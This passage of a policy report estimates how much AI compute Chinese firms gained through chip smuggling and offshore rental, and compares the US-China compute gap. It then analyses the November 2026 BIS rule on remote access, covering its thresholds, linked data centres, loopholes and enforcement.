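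The greatest disadvantage of renting is that the supply can stop. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned capacity for five to seven years, but these contracts are of little use if the host can no longer lawfully serve them. As Morrison Foerster explains, the November 2026 rule created that risk by requiring a licence for data centres that provide "significant" compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. A company with smuggled chips, by contrast, can keep using them until they break. Even if a renter is cut off, it keeps the models it has already trained, since it can store copies in China and run them on domestic chips.

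### Chinese models on other companies' chips

A Chinese model can run in a foreign data centre without a Chinese company renting the chips, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and others publish the parameters of many of their models for anyone to download. Bresnick notes that at least 16 companies headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. American providers such as Together AI and Fireworks run Chinese models on American chips for their own customers.

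When a foreign company runs DeepSeek's model for its customers, it chooses and pays for the hardware and decides what to run. DeepSeek cannot use those chips to train its next model. If the compute gap is measured by who uses the chips, they should not count as Chinese compute, even though they help DeepSeek's model spread. The arrangement does save DeepSeek some money, because it would otherwise need its own chips to serve those customers.

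If DeepSeek rented chips in Singapore to serve foreign customers, that would be offshore rental, but to the user the output might look identical to that of a DeepSeek model run by a foreign company. Measuring rental by looking for Chinese models on foreign servers would therefore count many chips that Chinese companies do not control. It would also miss training, which produces no public output until the developer releases the model.

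ByteDance's offshore rental is harder to classify because the company owns TikTok. Some of the chips it rents abroad may serve TikTok users outside China, while others train Doubao models for the Chinese market. Only the second use contributes directly to developing AI for China, and no published estimate separates the two.

### Records that would show the size of the market

The companies that own the chips could provide most of the information needed to measure how much computing power Chinese firms rent abroad. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served companies headquartered in China, and none would say. King knows of no provider that shares this information with the US government. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made cloud companies identify foreign customers, and ChinaTalk argues that a similar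 requirement is needed for a reliable estimate.

Hosts would have to find out who ultimately owned each customer and who paid the bill, because a customer's name alone may not show this. Alibaba used a Singaporean shell company, and the developer in the hard-drive case used a Malaysian one with local directors. Hosts would also need to report how many chips each customer used and for how many hours, because a contract for 10,000 chips that stand idle half the time supplies only half the computing its size suggests.

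Trade statistics cannot replace these records. Malaysia imported $3.4 billion worth of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in the whole of 2024, according to Huang and Lin. Even if all of it had been spent on Blackwell servers at Indosat's price, it would have bought about 78,000 chips, or just under 200,000 H100e. The statistics show how much hardware arrived but not who uses it, and the same data centres also serve Western customers. In one case, a Beijing company took over a lease on 200 servers that the data centre had set aside for an American cloud company, so the user changed while the chips stayed where they were.

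Nvidia may already have some data on how much computing power Chinese firms rent abroad, since enforcing a 51% non-Chinese quota would require it to know roughly how much of each partner's capacity Chinese customers use. Applications under the November rule could give BIS similar information about the hosts that apply, though customers with the most to hide might move to smaller providers. A full estimate would still require the American cloud companies' records, because a count of data centres in Southeast Asia would miss any chips that Chinese companies rent in the United States.

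## How much of the compute gap the leaks closed

On the median estimates, smuggling and offshore rental together more than doubled the computing power available to Chinese companies. By around the end of 2025, they had reduced the ratio of the rest of the world's AI compute to China's from about 17 to 1 to about 7 to 1. But they had closed only about a sixth of the absolute gap, and the rest of the world still had roughly 16 million H100e more than China.

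### The ratio for chips inside China

Epoch AI puts its median smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100e at roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of

660,000 ÷ 0.03 = 22 million H100e.

It also puts the chips in known smuggling allegations, nearly 300,000 H100e, at about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic stock of about 1.2 million H100e. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips brings the total to just under 1.9 million, and smuggled chips make up about a third of that.

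If nobody had smuggled chips into China, customers elsewhere would presumably have bought them. The rest of the world would then have had 20.8 million H100 equivalents to China's 1.2 million, or about 17 to 1.

| Smuggled through 2025 | China's stock, by location | Rest of the world to China | Five largest US owners to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million H100e | 17 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| 290,000 H100e (low end) | 1.5 million H100e | 14 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
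| 660,000 H100e (median) | 1.9 million H100e | 11 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 1.6 million H100e (upper end) | 2.8 million H100e | 7 to 1 | 6 to 1 |

The last column comes closer to comparing the two countries. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 15.6 million H100e. The total excludes xAI and the smaller American cloud companies but includes chips the five keep in other countries.

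The world total of 22 million is approximate because Epoch AI rounds the 3%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and about 16 million running. The two figures differ because new chips take around three months to come into service. Using 20 million as the world total would lower each ratio for the rest of the world by about a tenth.

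A Chinese government speech, which a reader pointed out to ChinaTalk, put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. If the figure is for 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, which is between the totals with and without smuggled chips. It would equal half that if the figure is for 8-bit operations. Either way, it is the same order of magnitude as the American estimates, although it is unclear whether Chinese officials include smuggled chips.

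Smuggling has a large effect on the ratio mainly because China's other supplies were small. To match the rest of the world, China would have needed to smuggle 9.8 million H100e on top of its other supplies, and the median smuggling estimate is about 7% of that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* had already judged that smuggling was unlikely to supply the millions of chips needed to significantly close the gap with the large American cloud companies. The later estimate supports that judgement, but neither figure includes offshore rental.

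### Adding the rented chips

Adding ChinaTalk's median estimate of rented compute, about 1.03 million H100e, brings the total that Chinese companies could use to 2.9 million. When chips are counted by user, the rest of the world has about 19.1 million, a ratio of 6.6 to 1. With King's lower rental estimate of 670,000 H100e, the ratio is 7.7 to 1. The five American companies would have a little over five times as much compute as Chinese users, or almost exactly five times as much if they owned all the rented chips and those chips were counted as China's instead of theirs.

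These ratios combine a world total for the end of 2025 with a ChinaTalk rental estimate from spring 2026, which may include clusters that were not yet running. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock grew at that rate, it would have gained about 6 million H100e in the first quarter of 2026. The ratio of 6.6 is therefore probably somewhat too low.

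It is also easy to count the same chip twice. An analyst who treats all 136,000 of Megaspeed's imported chips as rented to Alibaba and then adds Epoch AI's smuggling estimate counts the 50,000 disputed chips twice, which overstates the total by about 110,000 H100e. Smuggled servers that a Chinese company rents out inside China belong only in the smuggling figure.

The uncertainty about rental is much larger than any of these corrections. If Chinese users rented 9 million H100e, King's upper limit, they would have nearly 11 million in total, about as much as everyone else. King doesn't think this is likely, but nobody has published records that would rule out, say, 2 million.

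### Newer totals for 2026

In a newer estimate from October 2026, the Institute for Progress forecasts 4.6 million H100e of Chinese compute by the end of the year, counted by user. *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article, gives the institute's breakdown as 24% rented abroad and 22% smuggled. That is about 1.1 million H100e rented and 1 million smuggled. Without them China would have about 2.5 million, so the leaks again nearly double its compute.

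The comparable world total for December 2026 has to be extrapolated. If the stock grew 2.5-fold in 2026, like quarterly sales, it rose from 20 million H100e to 50 million. A more cautious total uses the institute's estimate of American production in 2026, which Hudson Institute testimony gives as 6.89 million B300 equivalents. At 2.5 H100e each, these add about 17 million, for a total of 37 million. If the five American companies still own 71%, they have between 26 million and 36 million H100e, or six to eight times as much as Chinese users. Without the leaks, they would have 11 to 14 times as much.

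Other recent figures are similar. Dan Wang's November 2026 essay *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency, puts US compute capacity at roughly seven times China's. In Rhodium Group's strict scenario, the US-to-China ratio for 2027 doubles from 6x to 12x. If the US stock is the same in both cases, smuggling, rental and licensed H200s together supply about half of the compute available to Chinese companies. That half includes legal sales, so it isn't a measure of evasion alone.

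The Institute for Progress puts the gap in compute used to train AI at about 16 to 1, according to ServerNews, which is wider than the six- to eightfold gap in compute of all kinds. Both figures could be right if American developers devote a larger share of their chips to training, or if many Chinese-made chips are suitable only for running finished models.

### Sales Washington allowed and chips China made

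ChinaTalk's count from the spring of 2026 separates the sources:

| Source | Median | 90% range | Share of median total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports: H20 | 224,000 H100e | Not given separately | 8% |
| Other legal imports | about 240,000 H100e | 395,000 to 570,000 for all legal imports | 8% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made | 904,000 H100e | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
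| Rented abroad | 1.03 million H100e | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |

Legal imports and smuggling gave China almost equal amounts of computing power. The legal imports include about 116,000 H800s, each as fast as an H100. China also bought about 198,000 A100s before October 2022 and about 121,000 of the A800s that replaced them, but together these older chips add only about 100,000 H100 equivalents. Companies did not evade any US rule to get these chips, so stricter enforcement would not have kept them out.

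Measuring in H100 equivalents (H100e) understates the H20's value to China. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, roughly three times the number of chips Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in. Each H20 has only about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, but it has high memory bandwidth, which matters for running models. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for that purpose.

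Buyers evidently valued the H20's memory. They spent almost $18 billion on H20s, or about $80,000 per H100e, while the servers in the Super Micro case cost about $18,000 per H100e at the manufacturer's prices. Arithmetic speed alone would not justify paying more than four times as much. The H20 sales may well have done more than all the smuggling to increase Chinese developers' capacity to serve users.

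Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips supplied 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024 but only 6% of the inference compute, with ranges of 1% to 40% and 1% to 30%. These shares are well below Epoch AI's estimate of one-third because they cover only that year, before the H20 ban and before smugglers had many Blackwell chips.

The H200 could matter more than the H20 because it matches the H100's arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk left out H200 orders because they were unconfirmed and in "regulatory limbo". If nine customers each bought the licensed maximum of 75,000 chips, they would receive 675,000 H100e, slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling.

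In October 2025 the Institute for Progress modelled a still more generous policy, which would allow sales of the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia designed for China. It forecast that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026. If the United States approved the B30A, that advantage would fall below four to one. In the most extreme case, in which every American chip designer could sell comparable products, China would add slightly more compute than the United States. These forecasts suggest that licensed sales could close more of the gap in one year than smuggling had in two years.

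Chinese-made chips are a larger source on paper than smuggling. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e, and Alibaba's chip unit is second with about 70,000. Some of Huawei's chips also came from a leak in the manufacturing controls, since TSMC made their dies.

Huawei stays far behind Nvidia even in a very optimistic forecast. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. The total computing power of its chips would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's chips are improving quickly. The Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei will make between 62,000 and 160,000 B300 equivalents in 2026, or at most about 400,000 H100 equivalents. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers brought more than that into China in 2025.

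### What the totals leave out

In these counts, an H100e has the same weight wherever it is, but training a frontier model requires many similar chips in one place. RAND has estimated that a Chinese developer would need about 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match a cluster of 100,000 B200s, and that the larger cluster would use more electricity and be harder to program. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's own site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

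Chinese developers' choices suggest that the leaked chips matter more for training than their share of total compute implies. Blablová and Rahman find in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely primarily on Nvidia. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that practitioners at the Chinese AI conference described Huawei's processors as about two generations behind, and that one called them "less than H100". It also says that frontier training in China relies largely on Blackwell-class chips that developers access through offshore partners. A million H100e of rented compute may therefore have advanced Chinese models more than a million H100e of Huawei chips.

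The adjustment for smuggled chips probably goes the other way. Many arrive in lots of a few hundred, and Nvidia doesn't repair them. Some have presumably stopped working, but ChinaTalk's total doesn't subtract them. Small lots are less of a handicap for running models than for training them, since separate servers can answer different users.

Smuggled chips also cost more, an effect of the controls that a count of delivered chips doesn't show. At the manufacturers' prices on Epoch AI's list of cases, 660,000 H100e would cost about $12 billion. At black-market prices 1.5 to 2 times as high, Chinese buyers would have paid an extra $6 billion to $12 billion, which they could not spend on other chips, electricity or engineers.

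The national ratio also doesn't measure the gap between leading companies. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, nearly as much as there was in all of China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) finds that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity. If it also had a fifth of the compute available to Chinese users, it would have nearly 600,000 H100e, about a third of OpenAI's total. A three-to-one gap between companies is much easier to work around than a seven-to-one national gap, although ByteDance's share leaves less for other Chinese developers.

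A company can train a good model without millions of H100e. Epoch AI calculates that a developer with one million could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. A single Chinese developer with all the smuggled chips would have been among the best-equipped in the world, even though the national compute gap would still have been more than ten to one.

The gap looks much smaller when measured by electrical capacity. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 gigawatts in the United States at the end of 2026, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. These totals cover data centres of every kind, including those that host websites and company records, and many Chinese sites have high vacancy rates. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e correspond to about 1.9 gigawatts. At that rate, 24 gigawatts could power more than 21 million H100e, about six times what the Institute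 for Progress's figures imply for chips inside China, so China has built far more capacity than it has AI chips to fill.

Measuring AI compute in gigawatts makes China's share look larger, even when only AI chips are counted, because older and less efficient chips use more electricity for the same work. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the world's AI compute at around 11% in gigawatts, based on Epoch AI's ownership data. Measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), China's share by location at the end of 2025 was between 5% and 9%, depending on whether smuggled chips are included.

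Electricity capacity provides a rough check on estimates of rented compute. Everlyn and colleagues expect overseas leasing by large Chinese companies to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts, which implies about 2 gigawatts in 2026. That would power about 1.8 million H100e if the space were filled with chips like OpenAI's. Some of the space is probably empty or serves ordinary internet traffic. But the figure excludes the hundreds of thousands of GPUs that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds, so the usual estimate of about one million H100e could be too low.

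### How the forecasts have done

The strong forecast was that the controls would preserve or widen a large compute gap between the US and China, and a large gap remains. American companies have roughly five to eight times as much compute as Chinese companies, counted by who uses it. The leaks have not brought China close to parity.

However, there is little sign that the gap has widened. Romeo Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* was that Chinese users' share of the world's compute would fall from 14% at the end of 2024 to 13% in 2027. The estimates above put their share at 13% around the end of 2025 and between 9% and 12% a year later. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a steady five-to-one gap between the US and China also looks accurate so far. Both forecasts allowed for leaks. The match is not conclusive, because the starting figures were also estimates and an error of a few percentage points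 could hide a real change.

Gregory Allen expected the performance gap to grow as American chips improved. The gap did grow for chips that China could buy legally, at least until the H200 decision, but smugglers and offshore data centres supplied the newer generations. Allen had warned about such evasion, so his forecast is better evidence of what well-enforced controls might have done than of what the actual controls did.

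Dario Amodei predicted that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. The median estimate of smuggled chips is worth about $12 billion at manufacturers' prices over two years, and even the low end is worth more than $5 billion. He was partly right about the difficulty of hiding it, since the allegations on Epoch AI's list cover nearly $5 billion worth of hardware, but most of them became public after the chips had moved. His larger prediction was that only companies in the United States and its allies would have millions of chips. No Chinese company appears to have that many, but he had assumed well-enforced controls, so his prediction has not been tested under the conditions he set.

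Leopold Aschenbrenner overestimated China's chip manufacturing, since Chinese-made chips were about 4% of the world's stock of AI chips. He was right that China would have plenty of electricity.

The controls clearly failed by Grunewald and Aird's standard of 25,000 smuggled chips a year. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is 66,000 for 2024 and 110,000 for 2025.

The weak forecast, that the controls would leave China with less compute than it would have had without them, has proved more accurate. Chinese companies paid heavy premiums for smuggled chips, rented computing power in countries where they had no other reason to operate, and kept using Nvidia hardware despite pressure from Beijing. They would have had little reason to do this if they could have bought what they wanted at home.

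Early reports about the November 2026 rule also suggest that rented chips were important to at least two leading developers. According to 정, the Chinese developer Zhipu has had difficulty with GLM-5.5, a model it planned to release that month, as overseas compute became harder to get. Moonshot AI expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses overseas compute entirely. These accounts cover only a few weeks, and a company that is behind schedule may blame the rule for delays that have other causes.

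The size of the controls' effect is unknown. The AI Futures Project estimated a fourfold difference in spending, which could account for much of the present gap when compute is counted by who uses it.

### Why a small model gap proves little about the leaks

Chinese models are closer to American ones than one would expect from the compute figures. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model whose parameters anyone can download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity. The Institute for Progress puts the general lag at about 6.5 months, and Wang puts it at six to nine. American developers also have stronger unreleased models, so the lag behind their best work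 may be longer.

Leaked chips cannot fully explain how China stayed so close. If a country's compute were all that mattered, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a developer with a seventh of the compute would be about 17 months behind, and one with a seventeenth about two years behind. On this crude calculation, the leaks saved China around seven months, and something else saved it most of another year. The gap between the leading companies is smaller than national totals suggest, but even a threefold gap would mean a lag of more than nine months.

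One likely cause of the small lag is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and the Institute for Progress also calls distillation a key factor. China denies that its developers do this aggressively and maliciously. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that Anthropic attributes the lag's small size to distillation as well as to smuggling and offshore compute. Anthropic competes with these developers and wants tighter rules on both. Chinese developers also have skilled researchers, published American methods to learn from, and chips they bought legally.

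The contributions of chips and distillation can depend on each other. A developer needs chips to train on another model's outputs, so distillation may have made each smuggled or rented chip more useful. If so, adding up separate contributions would be misleading, because removing either one could set China back by more than the share credited to it.

Changes in the lag over the next year will be more informative than its present size. If Chinese models fall further behind during 2027 while distillation continues, the most likely reason would be the loss of rented compute. If American developers also stop distillation in the same months, the two effects will be hard to separate. If the lag stays at three months, rental may still have mattered, because developers can keep building on models they trained before the rule, and smuggled chips or licensed H200s may replace some of the lost compute.

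## Licences, inspections and prosecution as remedies

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts both large-scale offshore rental and unlicensed chip shipments to the main transit countries. It covers nearly all the large rentals that reporters have documented and puts a government check near the start of the main smuggling routes. However, lawyers are already questioning some of its definitions, and BIS has few inspectors abroad to enforce it.

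### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it applies while the agency is still collecting comments. BIS writes "SI" where earlier rules had "AI" because of an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The new term does not change which chips the rule covers.

The part aimed at rental is an end-use control. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese customers. A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba counts too. Customers headquartered in Macau or the other countries in Group D:5, or whose ultimate parent is, are treated the same way. BIS will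 review applications case by case, so it can approve large rentals to China, although McGuire writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the rule prohibits them.

The rule regulates the chips and not the service, so it is narrower than the description in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which says it treats remote access as an export. US export law counts a change in how a chip is used as a transfer, even if the chip stays in its rack. According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre that bought chips for local customers therefore needs a licence before it gives Chinese companies access above the threshold. It needs one even if the current owner had no part in the original export. Hosts also cannot use the "de minimis" provisions, which normally exempt foreign-made products with only a small share of US content.

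A separate licence requirement covers advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction, but they are still subject to the end-use control. An American cloud company can therefore take chips to Johor without a destination licence, but needs an end-use licence if it knows the site will provide significant compute to ByteDance.

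In the example of the Malaysian company that buys one eight-H100 server, the seller would now need a licence to send the server to Malaysia. Unless the licence forbade it, the company could still rent the server to a developer in Beijing, because eight chips are only about 1% of the threshold for significant compute.

BIS also tightened the rules for factories that make chips to other companies' designs. These factories must presume an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip, and designers in certain places now have fewer ways to rebut the presumption. McGuire says this restores restrictions on Chinese shell companies ordering AI chips from TSMC and Samsung, which the government had not fully enforced.

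Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department used its powers under the 2018 Export Control Reform Act to issue the 132-page rule without prior notice and comment. The main dates are:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 21 December 2026 | Grace period ends for qualifying shipments already on their way |
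| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Existing hosts need a licence to keep providing significant compute to Chinese customers |

### The threshold in chips

BIS defines significant compute as more than 12 million TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

In autumn 2026 a large developer could have had a thousand times as many. The threshold is about 330 chips for the B200, which has a TPP of roughly 36,000. The last column of the table applies the rule to a cluster of 300 eight-chip servers, or 2,400 chips.

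| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | TPP of 300 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,400 | 11.98 million, just under the threshold |
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | 760 | 38 million, about 3 times the threshold |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 330 | 86 million, about 7 times the threshold |

The Chinese company whose engineers carried hard drives to Malaysia in 2025 rented about 300 servers. The data centre would need an end-use licence to provide them if the servers held H100s, but could still do so without one if they held A100s and it had no other Chinese customers.

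The other documented rentals are well over the threshold. INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwell chips in Jakarta exceed it about sevenfold if they are as fast as B200s. Tencent's 15,000 B200s exceed it about 45-fold, and ByteDance's 36,000 exceed it about 108-fold. BIS could have set the threshold several times higher and still covered all three.

Tan had proposed that BIS examine licences only for clusters large enough to train a frontier model, but the actual threshold is far lower. Even the 25,000 A100s that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4 come to about 125 million TPP, ten times the threshold, and frontier developers now use much larger clusters.

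A low threshold makes sense because TPP measures the chips' speed, not how long a customer uses them. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time. The H800 is as fast as the H100, so 760 H100s could in principle do the same work in about five months. A developer could therefore train a model of V3's size without exceeding the threshold, though not one of the much larger models that American companies were training by 2026.

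The threshold also leaves out customers who need only a little compute. Shenzhen University reportedly spent about $28,000 on Amazon's cloud, enough to rent roughly one chip for a year at $3 an hour. A weapons laboratory renting 50 chips would also be well below the threshold. Other end-use controls and sanctions lists may still forbid such a rental, but the host would have to know who the customer was.

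### Linked data centres

A Chinese company could try to stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s at each of ten sites. BIS tries to prevent this by adding up the compute across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

This should work fairly well against large training runs. Ten clusters can train one model only if they constantly exchange results, and the connections this requires would help show that the sites are linked. It should work less well against inference, because separate sites can each run a copy of a finished model and answer different users. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training at home and running models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. In 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training abroad and running models at home.

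ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies rented about 1.03 million H100e. Keeping all of it below the threshold would mean splitting it across more than 1,300 separate data centres. Many hosts would have to take part, and each would have to keep its sites unlinked. Developers are more likely to use small sites for part of their inference and look elsewhere for large training clusters.

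The test could also catch hosts that do not intend to evade it. Most cloud companies connect their data centres to back up files and move customers between them. If a host rents 200 H100s to Chinese companies at each of five such sites, no single site comes near the threshold, but the total of 1,000 H100s exceeds it if the sites are linked. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating Chinese customers' compute from other customers', and regards the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for public comments.

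Lawyers may also argue about whether to add up the compute a site provides to all its Chinese customers or count each customer separately. Morrison Foerster refers to compute provided to "companies" with Chinese headquarters, which suggests a combined total. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, refers to compute provided to "an entity", which could mean a separate count for each customer. On that reading, a site could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without an end-use licence.

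### Recommender systems and hidden customers

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products to show people, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. ByteDance owns TikTok and Alibaba runs online shops, so the exemption gives two of the largest known renters a lawful reason to use American chips in bulk.

Recommender systems can run on the same chips that train language models. A cluster could rank TikTok videos during the day and train a Doubao model at night, and an inspector looking at the servers could not tell which it was doing. To find out, the host would need to monitor the customer's programs or trust its description of them. Tan warned in May 2026 that rules based on how customers use the chips would leave cloud companies responsible for checking that use. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls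 for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) notes that the exemption has conditions, so enforcement may depend largely on whether those conditions require hosts to keep usage records.

It can also be hard to identify the customer. BIS requires hosts, foreign chip factories and exporters to check whether anyone in China or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. But the licence requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A company with Chinese investors and a real head office in Singapore might fall outside the requirement, and one that only claims to have a head office there would look the same on paper. The Megaspeed case shows how long such questions about a customer can go unresolved. Tan adds that shell companies can hide a customer's owners and that virtual private networks can hide where its staff log in from.

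The rule also covers "indirect" access and compute provided "for" a Chinese company, which presumably includes a Malaysian contractor that trains a model for ByteDance. The rule is less clear about a Singaporean company that rents chips, improves one of Alibaba's published models and later shares the results with Alibaba. Whether it did the work for Alibaba would depend on contracts and payments that BIS may never see.

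### Whether BIS may regulate remote use

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside its export regulations. BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein, which concludes that the November rule "materially narrows" the position without entirely overturning it.

BIS has the strongest legal case when a host wants new chips, because it can attach conditions on remote use to their export licences. It also has a reasonable argument when a host rents its existing chips to a new Chinese customer, because BIS can call the change of use a transfer.

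The doubtful case is a host that lawfully bought its chips in 2024, has served the same Chinese customer since and is not changing anything. BIS requires it to obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests BIS is relying mainly on the host's need for more American hardware. A growing company like Aolani in Malaysia would find the threat hard to ignore, while one that planned to run its current chips until they wore out would have less to lose.

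Morrison Foerster also thinks BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals are open to challenge. BIS calls the rule a "logical extension of existing controls", but that does not show that the existing controls already covered those rentals. Companies that relied on the 2009 opinion would have a strong argument against punishment for what they did before November, if the chips had reached them lawfully.

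### The dispute over Chinese subsidiaries abroad

BIS had already faced a related argument over chips that Chinese companies bought through subsidiaries abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule had incorporated most of the 2023 licence requirement for these sales. When the Trump administration declined to enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters were unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied.

BIS confirmed on 31 May, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the licence requirement for advanced chips applies to companies headquartered in China. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), by trade lawyers, interprets this to mean that the government had never suspended the requirement for those companies. Beijing criticised the move, but other lawyers also saw it as more of a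 clarification than a new restriction, according to *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026).

NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* instead describes a loophole that the Commerce Department created and left open for a year, and says nobody knows how many chips went through it. Both accounts can be true, because a confusing announcement may lead people to stop following a requirement that is still in force.

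The guidance let genuine data-centre operators that otherwise complied with the rules keep using and repairing their chips until further notice. Chips that Chinese subsidiaries had bought that year could stay in service, even though BIS's position implied that the sellers had needed licences. The choice was practical, because the bureau could not easily collect chips from data centres across Asia, but it meant that companies still benefited from having taken the risk of buying them.

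### What Congress could add

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The new bill would change the definition of an export to include remote access to compute, which would largely settle the argument over the 2009 opinion. According to Tan, BIS could then require cloud companies to verify their customers, and could seek civil or criminal penalties against companies that did not. The bill would not restrict any rental until BIS wrote regulations under it.

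It would also cover data centres inside the United States, which the November rule largely does not cover because a sale between two American companies is not an export. Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. The US government could inspect the chips in those data centres and cut off access, but analysts who count compute by user would still add the rentals to China's total.

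The same limit on BIS's authority lets Aivres, Inspur's Californian affiliate, keep buying Nvidia chips in the United States, which McGuire regards as a remaining loophole.

McGuire also expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act by the end of 2026, along with the AI Overwatch Act's limits on Blackwell sales. The MATCH Act would ban all sales to China of the Dutch company ASML's immersion lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet light to print the circuits on advanced chips. The two measures would limit what China can buy lawfully and what it can make, which would make leaked chips more valuable, but they would do little about smuggling or rental. The Chip Security Act, a separate proposal, covers checks on where chips are.

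### Inspectors, fines and delay

BIS now has to review licence applications for five more countries, find out who rents compute around the world and keep checking for smuggled chips. In June 2025, according to Grunewald and Fist, BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

The bureau did not write the new rule, and its press release credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The press release does not explain the arrangement, which may show that the White House cared about the result. But BIS staff will have to defend and interpret definitions that others drafted.

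Licences should make smuggling through the five countries harder, because a seller must now name the buyer to BIS before the chips leave. But smugglers can invent buyers in countries not on the list, such as India, which appears in the shipment records C4ADS traced. They could also claim the user is an American company with a data centre in Malaysia, because the exemption for American buyers would replace prior review with a report. The owner of a Texas shell company has already admitted lying to get chips.

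Inspections need fewer people than the number of chips suggests. Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would fill 17,000 eight-chip servers, but an inspector does not have to open them all. If 5% of the servers at a site are fake, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The inspector has to arrive without warning, choose the sample and turn the machines on, which apparently did not happen in the Super Micro case. BIS officers have no police powers in Malaysia or Singapore, so a surprise visit there depends on the local authorities or the owner letting them in.

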